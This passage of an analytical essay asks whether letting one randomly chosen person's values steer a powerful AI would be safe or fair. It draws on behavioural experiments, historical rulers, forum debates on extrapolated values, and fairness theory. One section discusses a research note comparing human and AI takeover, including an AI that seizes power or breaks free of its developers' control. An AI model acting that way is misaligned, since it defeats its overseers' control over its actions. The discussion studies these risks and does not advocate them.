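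Designers could instead keep everyone in the pool and restrict what the AI may do. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that a system of government can include people of all views while limiting which outcomes it permits. A ban on torture, for example, would take away nothing that most people want. If such limits cut the loss from an extreme draw from 100 to 10, the lottery would be worth 0.89 with 1 percent of the pool still dangerous. That is more than the screening test achieves even on its most favourable assumptions. The people who wrote the limits would gain some power over the future, but everyone else could read the limits and argue about them before the draw.

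## How people behave when chance gives them power

Personality tests describe people who have little power over anyone else. Experimenters can give someone power at random, at least over a sum of money, and watch what that person does with it. There are rougher versions of this experiment in history, in which a birth or a sudden death determined who ruled a country.

### Giving, taking and destroying

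In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player some money, and that player decides how much, if any, to pass to a stranger, who has no say. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the results of more than 100 of these experiments. On average, dictators gave away about 28 percent of the money. About 36 percent of them gave nothing, and about one in six split it equally.

A lottery picks one person rather than an average, though. If people treated the future as they treat this money, there would be more than a one in three chance of picking someone who kept everything. That assumption is doubtful, because keeping a windfall from a stranger who is no poorer than you is very different from letting that stranger starve.

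The standard game may also make people look too generous. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, re-analysed the data and confirmed most of Engel's findings, except that dictators gave significantly less when the rules also let them take money from the other player. One explanation is that many people don't want to make the meanest choice available. In the standard game that choice is giving nothing, but when people can also take, giving nothing looks fairly decent. The version with taking is the better comparison because a powerful AI could take from other people on the drawn person's behalf.

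Other experiments let people harm a stranger without gaining any money by it. Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, gave two players money and let each destroy some of the other's. In a version without fear of retaliation, players destroyed money in almost 40 percent of their decisions. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, let participants destroy someone else's money only if they gave up some of their own. Most still did it, and many seemed to care whether the other person deserved what they had.

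These results suggest that some ordinary people sometimes do harm even when they don't profit from it. But a participant who sees an option to destroy money may assume that the experimenter expects them to use it, and losing a few dollars in a laboratory does little harm.

### What happens when leaders get more power

Players in the dictator role all have about the same power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) varied that power in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They recruited 478 business students in Switzerland, randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders, and made the rest followers. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points to raise the follower's payment by 20, or gain 50 points by lowering the follower's payment by 60. The students later exchanged their points for money.

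Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had an extra option that earned them another 150 points and cost the followers 180. Leaders with one follower and no extra option had a 39 percent chance of making a harmful choice. The chance was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with the extra option, and 78 percent with both.

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, but the design allows another reading. The harmful choice always took 6 points from the followers for every 5 the leader gained, so a loss that fell on one person in the first case was split among three in the second. Leaders may have minded taking 20 points from each of three people less than taking 60 from one. That would still be worrying in a lottery over the whole world, where the person drawn could gain eight billion dollars by taking one dollar from everybody. The extra option tripled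 what a leader could gain by doing harm, so the increase it caused might reflect a bigger temptation rather than a change in the leader.

A second study examined whether leaders kept to their own standards. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 percent chose the harmful option. The experimenters announced this result to everyone, then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each. All the leaders began with one follower, but 72, again picked at random, received two more followers after five decisions and the extra harmful option after ten.

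Nearly all the leaders had rejected the harmful option beforehand. In the last ten decisions, 53 percent of those whose power stayed the same still chose it at least once, compared with 81 percent of those who gained power.

Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty made fewer harmful choices at the start, but gaining power affected them about as much as it did other leaders. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, screening the pool for honesty would exclude some people who would behave badly from the start, but power might still make the rest behave worse.

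How much this matters for the lottery depends on how the AI learns the drawn person's values. An AI that learned a student's values from the poll would almost always choose the default or the more generous option. One that learned them from the same student's decisions as a leader would often choose to harm the followers. Neither source is obviously the right one, because people may say what a responsible leader should do without caring much about it, but they also do things in a moment of temptation that they disapprove of and later regret.

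If the randomly chosen person never learned that they had been chosen, power could not corrupt them. The 81 percent figure is more worrying if they know and the AI either keeps updating its estimate of what they want or takes orders from them.

### Leaders chosen by lot

People might use power more modestly if they know they owe it to luck. The winner of a lottery has less reason than the winner of a contest to believe that they earned their position and deserve a larger share. *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this idea on 864 students in Zurich.

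The students worked in groups of six, each with one leader. In a third of the groups, the leader was the member who scored best on a general-knowledge test. In another third, the experimenters drew the leader at random from all six members. In the remaining groups, they drew the leader at random from the three best scorers. The University of Basel adopted this last method in 1718 for appointing professors, to stop powerful families from controlling the posts.

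Each leader then divided money between themselves and the other five. An equal split gave everyone 210 points. In the most selfish split, the leader took 370 and left 10 for each of the others, which cut the group's total from 1,260 points to 420. The table shows how many leaders chose one of the two selfish options. Its last two columns are estimates for leaders who greatly overestimated or underestimated their own test scores.

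| How the group got its leader | All leaders | Overconfident leaders | Underconfident leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best test score | 31% | 42% | 15% |
| Lot among all six | 29% | 32% | 27% |
| Lot among the top three | 27% | 10% | 55% |

Berger and colleagues emphasise that selfishness among overconfident leaders fell from 42 to 10 percent when the group combined a test with drawing lots. They suggest that winning a contest confirms these leaders' belief that they are exceptional, and that luck prevents this. But underconfident leaders were much more selfish under the same method, so the overall rate hardly changed. The theory does not explain this increase. With only 48 leaders for each method, both patterns could easily look different in a larger experiment.

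Random dictatorship corresponds to the second row, where the leader is drawn at random from everyone. Those leaders behaved almost exactly like the winners of the test, and the difference was not statistically significant even among overconfident people. A random draw may be fairer than a contest, and it keeps out people who scheme to win, but this experiment gives little reason to think being chosen at random makes a person more humble.

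Cities that used lots rarely relied on them to give one person great power. Athens filled its council by lot, but the council had 500 members and prepared business for an assembly of the citizens. Venice used several rounds of lots in choosing its chief magistrate, the doge, but the last step was an election. To see what individuals do with power over a whole country, we have to look at rulers who gained or lost it through other kinds of accident.

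### Leaders who died in office

It is hard to tell how much a ruler matters by comparing countries that do well with those that do badly, because a country's condition also affects who rules it. For example, voters are more likely to remove a president when the economy is weak. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. In his lecture slides, *Leaders*, Olken compares these changes of leader to a random experiment, since the timing of a heart attack has nothing to do with the economy.

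They found 57 suitable deaths between 1945 and 2000. For each one, they compared the country's average economic growth in the five years before the death with its growth in the five years after. The changes were larger than usual for those countries over similar periods. When they repeated the test with false dates, five or six years before the real deaths, they found nothing unusual.

The changes imply that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six of their peers, adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Among autocrats, the figure was 2.1 points. After 20 years under such an autocrat, the economy would be about 50% larger than under an average one. The deaths had no detectable effect in democracies. The effect among autocracies was strongest where the ruler faced no political parties or no legislature.

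In some countries, economic growth changed sharply after a leader died. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 percent a year afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after his death. But *Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, points out that evidence that leaders matter in general does not show how much any particular leader contributed. Machel's government was also fighting a guerrilla war, and his successor moved towards peace.

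On average, growth neither rose nor fell when a leader died, so the successors as a group were no better or worse than the people they replaced. Jones and Olken also found that growth did not improve more when the leader who died had ruled for a long time. This is some evidence against the idea that years in power steadily corrupt people, although a ruler can become much crueller without any change in the growth rate. The deaths did not lead to unusual changes in wars either, but wars are rare, and 57 cases may be too few to detect an effect.

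### Monarchs who inherited their thrones

Chance determined when these leaders died but not who replaced them. Hereditary monarchy is closer to a lottery in how it picks leaders, because the crown usually passed to the eldest living son, whatever he was like. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) covers 339 reigns in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800.

Royal inbreeding provides an unusual source of chance variation in rulers' mental abilities. Royal families married relatives for centuries without knowing that this could damage their children's minds. Carlos II of Spain, who ruled in the late seventeenth century, was the son of an uncle and his niece. Because earlier generations had also intermarried, he was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. He did not speak until he was four, and Spain declined under his rule. Carlos III, who inherited the same throne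 in 1759, had parents who were only distant cousins. He governed capably, and the country prospered.

To test whether such cases were typical, Ottinger and Voigtländer predicted each monarch's ability from how inbred they were, then checked whether predicted ability was related to how the state fared. This removes much of the risk that a prosperous country made its king look clever. Monarchs one standard deviation higher in ability expanded their territory by about 16 percent more during their reigns, and their urban population by about 14 percent more. They fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles.

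The ratings of ability come from Frederick Adams Woods, a biologist who in the early twentieth century graded Europe's past rulers and the condition of their states. His opinion of a country could have influenced his grade for its king, but he believed that marriage within successful dynasties produced better rulers, so his theory would have biased the grades against this result. Ottinger and Voigtländer also regraded the rulers and states and reached similar conclusions.

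As with the modern autocrats, the effect depended on how constrained the ruler was. Where a parliament or other institution substantially limited the monarch, ability made no detectable difference to territory or urban population. In England, the link between the ruler's ability and the state's success disappeared after 1600, as Parliament gained power over the Crown.

Two studies of very different periods found that rulers' personal qualities matter most when nobody can restrain them. A randomly chosen person with a powerful AI would face fewer restraints than any of these rulers. But the quality that mattered most in the monarchs was intelligence, which the AI would supply. It could run an economy well even for someone as incapable as Carlos II. The person would contribute the aims, and these studies provide much less evidence about those. Territorial gains count as success for a capable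 king, even though many of them were losses for his neighbours.

### Whether autocrats are typical people

Most autocrats wanted power, competed for it, and beat others who wanted it too, so they are not random people. This weakens an objection sometimes raised against giving a random person great power, which is that every autocracy has already tried it, nearly always with terrible results for everyone else. Bendahan and colleagues note that corrupt people may seek power, so corruption among the powerful does not show that power caused it.

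Even a moderate advantage for ruthless people in gaining power could make rulers a very poor guide to how people in general would behave. Suppose 1 percent of people are ruthless enough to kill their rivals, and that this makes them 20 times as likely as others to rule a country. They would make up about 17 percent of rulers. Someone who judged humankind by its rulers would overestimate the chance of randomly drawing such a person by a factor of 17.

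Heirs to thrones are a better test, since nobody selected them for ambition. Their record is mixed. Of the 339 reigns in Ottinger and Voigtländer's data, Woods judged that the state did clearly well in 143, clearly badly in 104, and neither in 92. He considered finances, armies and national prestige as well as the general condition of the people, so a good grade does not mean that the ruler was kind. Still, the grades suggest that hereditary succession did not normally lead to disaster.

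Heirs are still far from a random sample of humanity, since all of these monarchs came from a few related families. They grew up in palaces among people who deferred to them, and many spent their childhoods expecting to rule. A farmer or a nurse drawn by lot might have more sympathy for ordinary people, having been one of them. But an heir had years to prepare and had advisers who had served the previous ruler, while the farmer or nurse would gain total power in a day, having had none before.

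Chance really did select the laboratory leaders, but from business students and other volunteers at Swiss universities, and the stakes were very small. No leader in Bendahan and colleagues' second study earned more than $98. The followers were strangers whom the leaders could not identify, and they went home with some money whatever happened. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin lives, or greedier if they could gain a fortune.

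### Ruling without allies or rivals

The greatest difference between the historical rulers and a person chosen by lottery is that the rulers needed allies and feared rivals. A powerful AI could remove both the need and the fear, and there are reasons to expect that this would make the person behave better, or worse.

Much of what autocrats do to other people is a means of staying in power. They jail critics, reward loyal generals with other people's property, and kill possible successors. Jones and Olken describe Sékou Touré's rule in Guinea as one of paranoia and violent purges. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no practical reason for purges, and could safely let people criticise them, vote on local matters and leave. This assumes the ruler's fear would fade once the danger had gone, which is doubtful in someone paranoid. But an AI that acted on the randomly chosen person's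 values and judged threats accurately would not need to share that person's fears.

Generosity would also be a smaller sacrifice in a much richer world. Suppose a powerful AI made the world economy 100 times as large as it is now, and the drawn person gave away 28 percent, the average in the dictator game. Everyone else would have about 28 times what they have today. But if the drawn person gave nothing, everyone else would have nothing, however large the economy became. The outcome for everyone else therefore depends less on the average share than on how many of the 36 percent who gave nothing in the game would still keep everything when they no longer had any use for it.

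One reason to expect worse behaviour is that a ruler's dependence on other people also protects those people. Medieval kings taxed towns' trade, so they had a reason to want the towns to prosper. Even a callous dictator needs healthy workers and soldiers who don't mutiny. Someone whose AI did all the work and fighting would lose nothing by neglecting the rest of humanity. Fear of revolt and officials' reluctance to carry out atrocities also restrain rulers. In the experiment on destroying money, players did a good deal of damage when they had no retaliation to fear.

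The historical studies suggest that removing restraints makes results more extreme in both directions, since good autocrats helped their economies and bad ones hurt them. If the gains and losses were about equal, a wider spread would leave the average unchanged. But if the worst the person chosen could do is 100 times as bad as the best is good, as in the earlier examples, a wider spread makes the lottery worse on average.

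Which effect would be stronger depends on why a person would do harm. A ruler who kills out of fear would no longer have a reason to, but one who wants heretics to suffer would still want it and would no longer face obstacles. The destruction experiments suggest that a willingness to hurt others for no profit is fairly common when the harm is trivial. Experimenters could not ethically test how many people would still be willing if the harm were grave.

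## Whether reflection would improve a randomly drawn person's values

An AI that followed extrapolated values would act on what the drawn person would want after long reflection, rather than on what they asked for when they first gained power. If reflection reliably made people kinder, many of the people counted as dangerous in the surveys would be harmless, and the lottery would be much safer than the behaviour of kings and student leaders suggests.

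Nobody has measured whether reflection would improve a randomly drawn person's values. No one has ever had unlimited time to think, accurate answers to every question and nothing to fear from rivals, so the only evidence is arguments, many of them from online discussions in 2026. The percentages in those discussions are guesses.

### The hopeful case

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued for the optimistic view in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, choosing Putin as a hard case. He argued that ruthless people are still human, and that what they would want on reflection is probably far better than an empty universe. He did not claim that all minds would agree if they thought for long enough, and he expected most animals and most current AI systems to end up with very different values from ours.

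Part of the argument is that a person with a powerful AI would not need the cruelty that keeps dictators in power. Habryka expected the person's remaining wishes to be mostly ordinary. Brutal rulers have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. Most people also want children and grandchildren, and he thought this wish alone would eventually fill the universe with people.

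Caring can also spread from person to person. If the drawn person wants their sister to be happy, and she would be miserable if her friends were suffering, the AI has a reason to look after her friends too. If everyone cared about 20 people and none of these circles overlapped, eight steps would reach all of humanity. Real circles overlap a lot, and concern weakens with each step. If it halved each time, someone eight steps away would receive 1/256 of it. That might be plenty in a very rich world, but it would not help a group that everyone in the chain despised.

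Another worry is that the AI would cause suffering as a by-product, as factory farming does. Habryka replied that the ideal source of beef is muscle and fat grown without a cow, in something like a factory, and that this tissue would feel nothing. He expected that minds designed for a single job wouldn't suffer either, because animals probably evolved to suffer for reasons that would not apply to such minds. If the most efficient design did involve suffering, the drawn person would need to care about it only a tiny amount for the AI to use another design.

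The hardest cases are people who want their enemies to suffer. Habryka pointed out that such a person has only so many enemies to torture. A thousand victims in a civilisation of a trillion people would be one person in a billion. The ruler would have to create vast numbers of new victims to ruin such a future, and Habryka thought that very few people would want to.

### Wishes that might survive reflection

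Thane Ruthenis, in a reply to Habryka's essay, thought that many people enjoy frightening and humiliating others for its own sake. Their ideal world might include a class of people for everyone else to mistreat. Someone might also want sinners to burn because God commands it, then lose their faith and still feel that a just world must punish the wicked. The survey about creating hell in an earlier section tested something close to this by asking people to imagine that no hell existed.

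Habryka answered that few people would choose to keep false beliefs that affected the whole future, and that a desire to terrorise others probably would not grow as a person's resources did. Other participants doubted this, and one argued that people who love cruelty might explore new forms of it as eagerly as others explore art, and would want to share it with the people they love.

Kaj Sotala described a kind of hatred that no amount of revenge satisfies. Someone who hates Bob this way puts him through the worst pain possible, is furious that Bob isn't suffering even more, and can only add to the suffering by making more copies of Bob. Habryka thought that a person who reflected would see this hatred as a compulsion and be glad to lose it. Sotala agreed that some would, but thought others would realise that giving up their hatred would mean less pain for Bob, and would therefore make sure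 that reflection never threatened it.

The AI might be able to satisfy a sadist without a victim, by providing the feeling of power if that is what the sadist wants. One commenter suggested asking whether a person would still want something if it stopped feeling good. Most people stop watching a film they don't enjoy, but parents keep looking after a baby through a miserable night. If sadists want cruelty only for the feeling, a convincing imitation would be enough. Habryka himself was wary of this argument, because it could make every wish look like a wish for pleasure.

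His claim about specially designed minds has a more serious weakness. He suggested that if a ruler wanted admirers or enemies to defeat, the AI would build minds so specialised for the role that they could hardly suffer. Another commenter noted that he did not apply the same reasoning to good wishes. A ruler who wanted cheerful subjects might get minds so specialised for cheerfulness that they could hardly enjoy anything. People may care more fully about their friends than about admirers, which would protect the friends. It is less clear that they care this way about the trillions of strangers on whom Habryka's hopeful future depends.

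Comparing a ruler's victims with a trillion happy strangers is reassuring only if those strangers exist, and a selfish ruler might never create them. Ruthenis imagined a ruler who stored most of the universe's resources to prolong their own life and kept only a small court, whose members lived and died at the ruler's whim. If the court had 10,000 people and the ruler tormented 1,000 of them, one person in ten would be a victim.

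Even without hatred, indifference could cause suffering on a large scale. Someone who loved wild nature and never thought about what animals feel might have the AI cover thousands of planets with forests, where animals would starve and eat one another forever. The AI could not substitute imitation animals that feel nothing, because the person would want real ones.

### How the answer depends on the procedure

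The reply post *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* uses Hitler to show that the same person's reflection could lead to opposite results, depending on what he gained first. If he first gained perfect knowledge of economics, sociology and psychology, he might realise that Jews had not caused the things he blamed them for, and give up his hatred. But if he first gained the power to edit his own mind, he might make his hatred permanent before learning anything, for fear that learning would change his values.

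Fixing his hatred of Jews in place would have been irrational even for Hitler if he hated them only because he wrongly thought they were causing harm, since it could only get in the way of what he really wanted. But he would have had to know that the belief was false before he could see the mistake, and he might also have come to value the hatred for itself.

Another participant in the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* compared values to acquired tastes. Most people dislike their first beer. Some persist, come to love it and are glad they did, while those who give up don't miss it. Neither group has made a mistake. If concern for strangers is also partly an acquired taste, two equally careful extrapolations of one person's values could differ, with one producing a kind ruler and the other an indifferent one.

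In 2004, Yudkowsky used the word "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and he meant his procedure to consider many ways those wishes could develop. That procedure can look for agreement across all of humankind, but under the lottery it would have only one person's wishes to extrapolate. If half of the possible outcomes are kind and half are cruel, the designers need a rule for choosing between them, and choosing at random would add a second lottery.

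Whoever designs the reflection process would have to decide which version of the person to start from. Someone may want different things at 25 and at 60, or before and after a religious conversion. If the AI settled the matter by talking to the person, its questions would influence the answers.

One safeguard is to let the person's present self inspect each change and reverse it. Participants in the same discussion distinguished two dangers this might help detect. A change might have a terrible side effect, which a short trial would reveal. Or a thousand small changes, each acceptable to the person who made it, might produce someone the original person would have hated, which only a long trial would reveal. But a veto can block improvements too. An ancient Roman who could reject any future self that seemed too strange might never come to oppose slavery.

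Some rulers might not reflect at all. Zach Stein-Perlman, who also replied to Habryka, tentatively suggested that Putin might not listen to an AI that contradicted his convictions or implied he was a bad person. Habryka thought that anyone who lived for centuries would have to work hard to avoid changing. But a ruler could become much cleverer and better informed without questioning what they wanted. The designers could avoid this problem by having the AI compute the person's considered values without asking permission, but then they would be deciding how the person reflects.

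### What the guesses imply

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* sorts people by what they would do with godlike knowledge and control over their own minds. The "CEV-nice" would become benevolent. "CEV-monsters" would still hurt people even when they no longer had any practical reason to. The "CEV-insane" would destroy what almost everyone values, including things they value themselves. For example, someone who believes that death gives life meaning might make everyone mortal again. The post's very rough guess is that 5 to 50 percent of people are CEV-monsters.

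Commenters gave lower figures. One guessed that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy, and another that fewer than 5 percent would want large-scale suffering after reflection. Habryka gave a probability of about 3 percent that Putin actively values torture. He placed Putin around the 90th percentile for evil, so he would presumably give a lower figure for a random person.

Suppose 1 percent of draws are extreme. By the break-even formula from the section on dangerous draws, the lottery is then better than an empty future only if an extreme draw is less than 99 times as bad as an ordinary draw is good. If 5 percent of draws are extreme, the limit is 19 times.

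The guesses don't all cover the same people, though. Someone who would torture a few old enemies and let everyone else flourish might count as a monster in the post, but the commenter who guessed 5 percent put such people in a separate group and considered the worlds they would create fairly good overall.

Habryka also disputed the estimate that at least 500 million people are ideological fanatics. The essay that made the estimate describes fanatics as people whose minds no evidence can change, but it counts people by their support for ideological violence. Habryka argued that most of the people counted would moderate their views if those around them did. One defender of the essay agreed that the count was too high for the strict description, and guessed that about a quarter of the Christians included would fit it. If Habryka is right, reflection might change most of the people counted, provided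 it exposed them to people who disagreed. But if the person chosen controlled their own surroundings, they could keep such people away.

### Why trust another person's values at all

Even a kind ruler could be a bad choice if small differences in values lead to very different futures. Yudkowsky has argued that they do when the ruler is an AI. An AI that shared every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay a single perfect experience forever, a future he considered almost worthless. Carlsmith asked in *An even deeper atheism* why the same argument would not apply to other people, since their values also differ from yours.

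For example, a society might divide ten units of effort between comfort and freedom, and you might value the result by multiplying the two amounts. An equal split is worth 5 × 5 = 25 to you. Dana cares only about comfort, but the law and other people's resistance prevent her from moving more than one unit from freedom to comfort. The result is worth 6 × 4 = 24 to you, so the disagreement matters little. An AI that could overcome all resistance would put all ten units into comfort for her, and the result would be worth 10 × 0 = 0 to you.

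The loss depends on multiplying comfort and freedom together. If you added them instead, every split would be worth 10 to you, and Dana could do no harm. Nobody knows whether multiplying or adding better describes how one person would value another's ideal world.

Carlsmith gave some reasons for concern. Some of his own friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss or with life inside a perfect simulation, both of which Yudkowsky had used as examples of how the future could lose its value. People who want to maximise happiness and people who want to minimise suffering support many of the same charities today, but with total power the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it.

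The usual answer is that people would come to agree if they reflected. Carlsmith called this a strong and convenient factual claim that nobody had yet defended. Human beings have similar genes and brains, but it is unclear from the argument about small differences how similar two people must be before one can safely rule the other. Another possible answer is that selfish wishes have a limit, so a ruler who had satisfied them would use the remaining resources for other people. Carlsmith noted that if this makes a human ruler safe, designers could try to build an AI whose wishes have limits too.

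Taken to its conclusion, the argument absurdly implies that you could not trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself after a novel had slightly changed your values. Carlsmith did not accept that conclusion, and thought that many people would create a far better future than an AI with an arbitrary goal. A commenter objected that if people with different values were so dangerous, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. But each new baby gets only a tiny share of power, not all of it as the person chosen by the lottery would.

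For Carlsmith, that concentration was a large part of the problem. People who disagree manage to live together partly because laws and rival powers prevent any one of them from ruling everything, so the others never find out what that person would do. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus asked what makes some people unsafe in that position, and named malevolent personality traits and fanatical ideologies as his greatest worries. Screening for both would still leave the ordinary differences that Carlsmith described.

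### A random person, a usurper and an AI

Someone might accept a random person's rule to avoid an AI that pursues its own goals. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) expected future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly selected person. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, while developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely. He was less sure about systems trained mainly to complete economic tasks, which might care about little besides efficiency.

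His main comparison, however, was between a person who seizes power and an AI that seizes power. Each is probably worse than the average person or AI. A person who takes over the world is more likely than others to be callous or manipulative, and might want revenge. If an AI takes over, its training has failed in at least one important way.

How much worse than average a person or AI system that seizes power is likely to be depends on how much people or AI systems vary. For example, values could be scored on a scale where people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If the scores follow bell curves and only those below −1 seize power, the people who seize power average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8, even though the typical AI is better than the typical person. Davidson doubted that a single cut-off was the right model,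 because seizing power depends more on a willingness to break rules than on long-term goals. An AI could have good goals but no respect for anyone's right to refuse them. Overall, he leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to the lottery, because the drawn person has not seized power. In the example, a random person averages 0, which is better than either kind of usurper. If the alternative to the lottery is an AI takeover, the relevant comparison is between an unselected person and an AI that has already broken free of its developers' control. Davidson's first comparison, which favours the AI, applies when the alternative is a well-trained AI that has not rebelled.

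Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought the choice between the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human would be close. He thought he would probably pick Claude, depending on how the extrapolation worked. Yudkowsky thought the model had come at most a millionth of the way to matching a person. He expected that, given vastly more options, none of its underlying preferences would lead to the complicated things a humane person would want.

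Much of the disagreement concerned what to extrapolate. Hubinger was optimistic partly because he expected Claude to defer to a reasonable extrapolation of what humans want. One participant objected that a rock with "ask Evan" written on it would pass the same test. Extrapolating from what the model says and does might produce something close to human values, while extrapolating from whatever causes that behaviour might produce very strange values. The student leaders in the previous section pose the same problem, since they condemned selfish choices and then made them. Even if an AI defers to people, its designers still have to decide which people, and the lottery was meant to answer that question.

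### Better than nothing or good enough to choose

Habryka compared Putin's considered values with an empty universe or one that an AI had filled with things no human wants. He used the comparison to argue against rushing to build AI before a rival country does, because he thought having no human in charge was more dangerous than having the wrong one. He still wanted many people's values to count, and he opposed giving the future to whoever raced hardest for it. A lottery would at least avoid that, since winning the race would not improve anyone's chance of being drawn.

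In the discussion of *Some biases and selection effects in AI risk discourse*, one side held that nearly all the possible gain comes from reaching some utopia instead of extinction, and much less from which utopia it is. The other replied that one person's utopia could be worse than death to someone else. Even if the first side is right, its argument shows only that the lottery is better than extinction, and people who can still choose how to govern an AI have other options.

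For example, suppose extinction is worth 0, the lottery 0.4, and an arrangement that gives everyone some influence 0.6. The lottery would be the better choice only if holding out for the shared arrangement carried a risk of extinction above one in three, because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. Habryka's argument makes the lottery attractive in an emergency, when people have no time to agree on anything better.

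*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* offers a reason to expect a joint decision to do better than a lottery. Kind people want good things for everyone, and indifferent people may not object as long as the AI leaves them alone. In a group of one kind person and nine indifferent ones, the lottery has a 10 percent chance of picking the kind person, but a joint decision could follow that person's wishes every time. This works only if nobody in the group is hostile. Under one method of joint decision, Cederborg's fanatics could extract concessions by threatening everyone else.

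### Facts, values and the meaning of reflection

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as how many people would still want others to suffer after learning everything relevant, whether hatred grows with the power to act on it, and whether selfish rulers would leave most of the universe unused. Habryka suggested a simple survey on whether people would want to keep believing things that were false. Studies of people who have left violent movements could also help, though they would mostly miss those who never leave. Neither method could show what someone would want after a thousand years of thought.

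Other disagreements are about what matters, and would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, including those about human psychology. One participant in the discussion of Habryka's essay would prefer no new future to a paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physics allowed. Habryka asked a critic with similar views to consider a wonderful life that included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. The critic replied that the comparison works only if endless torture is no worse than the same amount of torture in scattered instants, and if good moments can make up for bad ones at other times and in other people's lives.

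The rest of the dispute comes from how "reflection" is defined. One critic told Habryka that his conclusion depended mostly on mathematics that nobody had written, and only a little on what Putin is like. The designers would have to write that mathematics before a draw, deciding what the person learned first, how to treat lines of reflection that reached different conclusions, and whether the person's present self could veto the result. If many people could end up either kind or cruel, those decisions might affect the future more than which person the lottery picked.

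## Whether equal chances make the outcome fair

Even if long reflection made the chosen person kind and wise, everyone else would live under a stranger's values, and some of them would call that unfair. The organisers could reply that everyone had the same chance of being chosen. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about how good this reply is, usually in cases involving kidneys, lifeboats or votes.

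### Why a fair chance seems to matter

After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have drawn lots, according to *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992). He thought only such a method put people with equal rights on an equal footing and guarded against partiality and oppression.

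Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires a random choice, and argued that utilitarianism could not give an adequate answer. In his later theory of fairness, you have a claim to something if somebody owes it to you in particular, as a doctor owes treatment to a patient. Fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the doctor can satisfy only one of them, but tossing a coin gives both the same chance. Broome called this chance a "surrogate satisfaction".

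The coin toss is still only second best. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that it gives the patients equal chances but unequal outcomes, since only one gets the kidney. Throwing the kidney away would be perfectly fair, because both would get nothing. The doctor should use it anyway, because the benefit outweighs the unfairness. Piller also imagines cases where people prefer that nobody wins: children who would rather give up a Sunday outing than see a sibling win the toss over where to go, and rival states that would rather cancel a prestigious project than risk losing it to each other.

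Control of a powerful AI might be a prize of that kind. If everyone has an equal claim to choose its values, it would be perfectly fair for nobody to choose them, which might mean not building the AI. A lottery would be fairer than letting the developers keep control, but its benefits would have to outweigh the unfairness of one person winning. *Fairness between competing claims* (Saunders, 2010) criticised Broome for treating fairness as purely relative. If fairness also requires satisfying people's claims, giving the AI to nobody is unfair too, but a lottery would do little better because it would satisfy only one claim in eight billion.

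### Diamond's example and Harsanyi's reply

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a theory of social choice that gave no value to a fair chance in itself. In 1955 he argued that if individuals and society both choose rationally under uncertainty, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example of two identical people, A and B, and one indivisible good that is worth 1 to whoever gets it. If the government gives it to A, the total is 1 + 0 = 1. If the government tosses a coin, the expected total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The two policies are equally good by Harsanyi's sum, but many people think the coin toss is better because it gives B a chance.

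Epstein and Segal developed a family of welfare measures consistent with Diamond's view. A simple one multiplies the two people's expected utilities. Giving the good to A scores 1 × 0 = 0, and tossing a coin for it scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An arrangement certain to be worth 0.9 to each person would score 0.81, so someone who agrees with Diamond can still prefer a good compromise to a lottery.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people's talents and circumstances already come partly from chance, through what he called "the great biological lottery produced by nature", and he saw no reason why an official draw should be fairer. Few of us think scientists should reshuffle everyone's genes at random to make things fair. By the same reasoning, luck has already helped to decide who runs an AI company, so a draw would add no fairness. A defender of the draw could answer that money and ambition also helped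 to decide it, and that a draw would cancel those advantages. Epstein and Segal accept that natural chance can serve as well as a coin toss, though unlike Harsanyi they think chance of some kind has value.

Another objection is that if one toss is good, a second should be just as good, so B should get another chance when A wins, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer that A and B no longer have equal claims once the coin has landed. If the government tosses a second time whenever A wins the first, A has a 1/4 chance of getting the good and B has a 3/4 chance. The product of their chances is then 3/16, which is worse than the 1/4 from a single toss.

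An equal chance of winning gives the losers a reason to accept the result, but a much weaker one when the draw is enormous. If people agreed to draw again whenever the lottery picked one particular person, Dana, she would lose a one in eight billion chance that everyone else kept. That would be unfair to her, but it is a small unfairness to weigh against what an AI governed by her values might do to everyone else.

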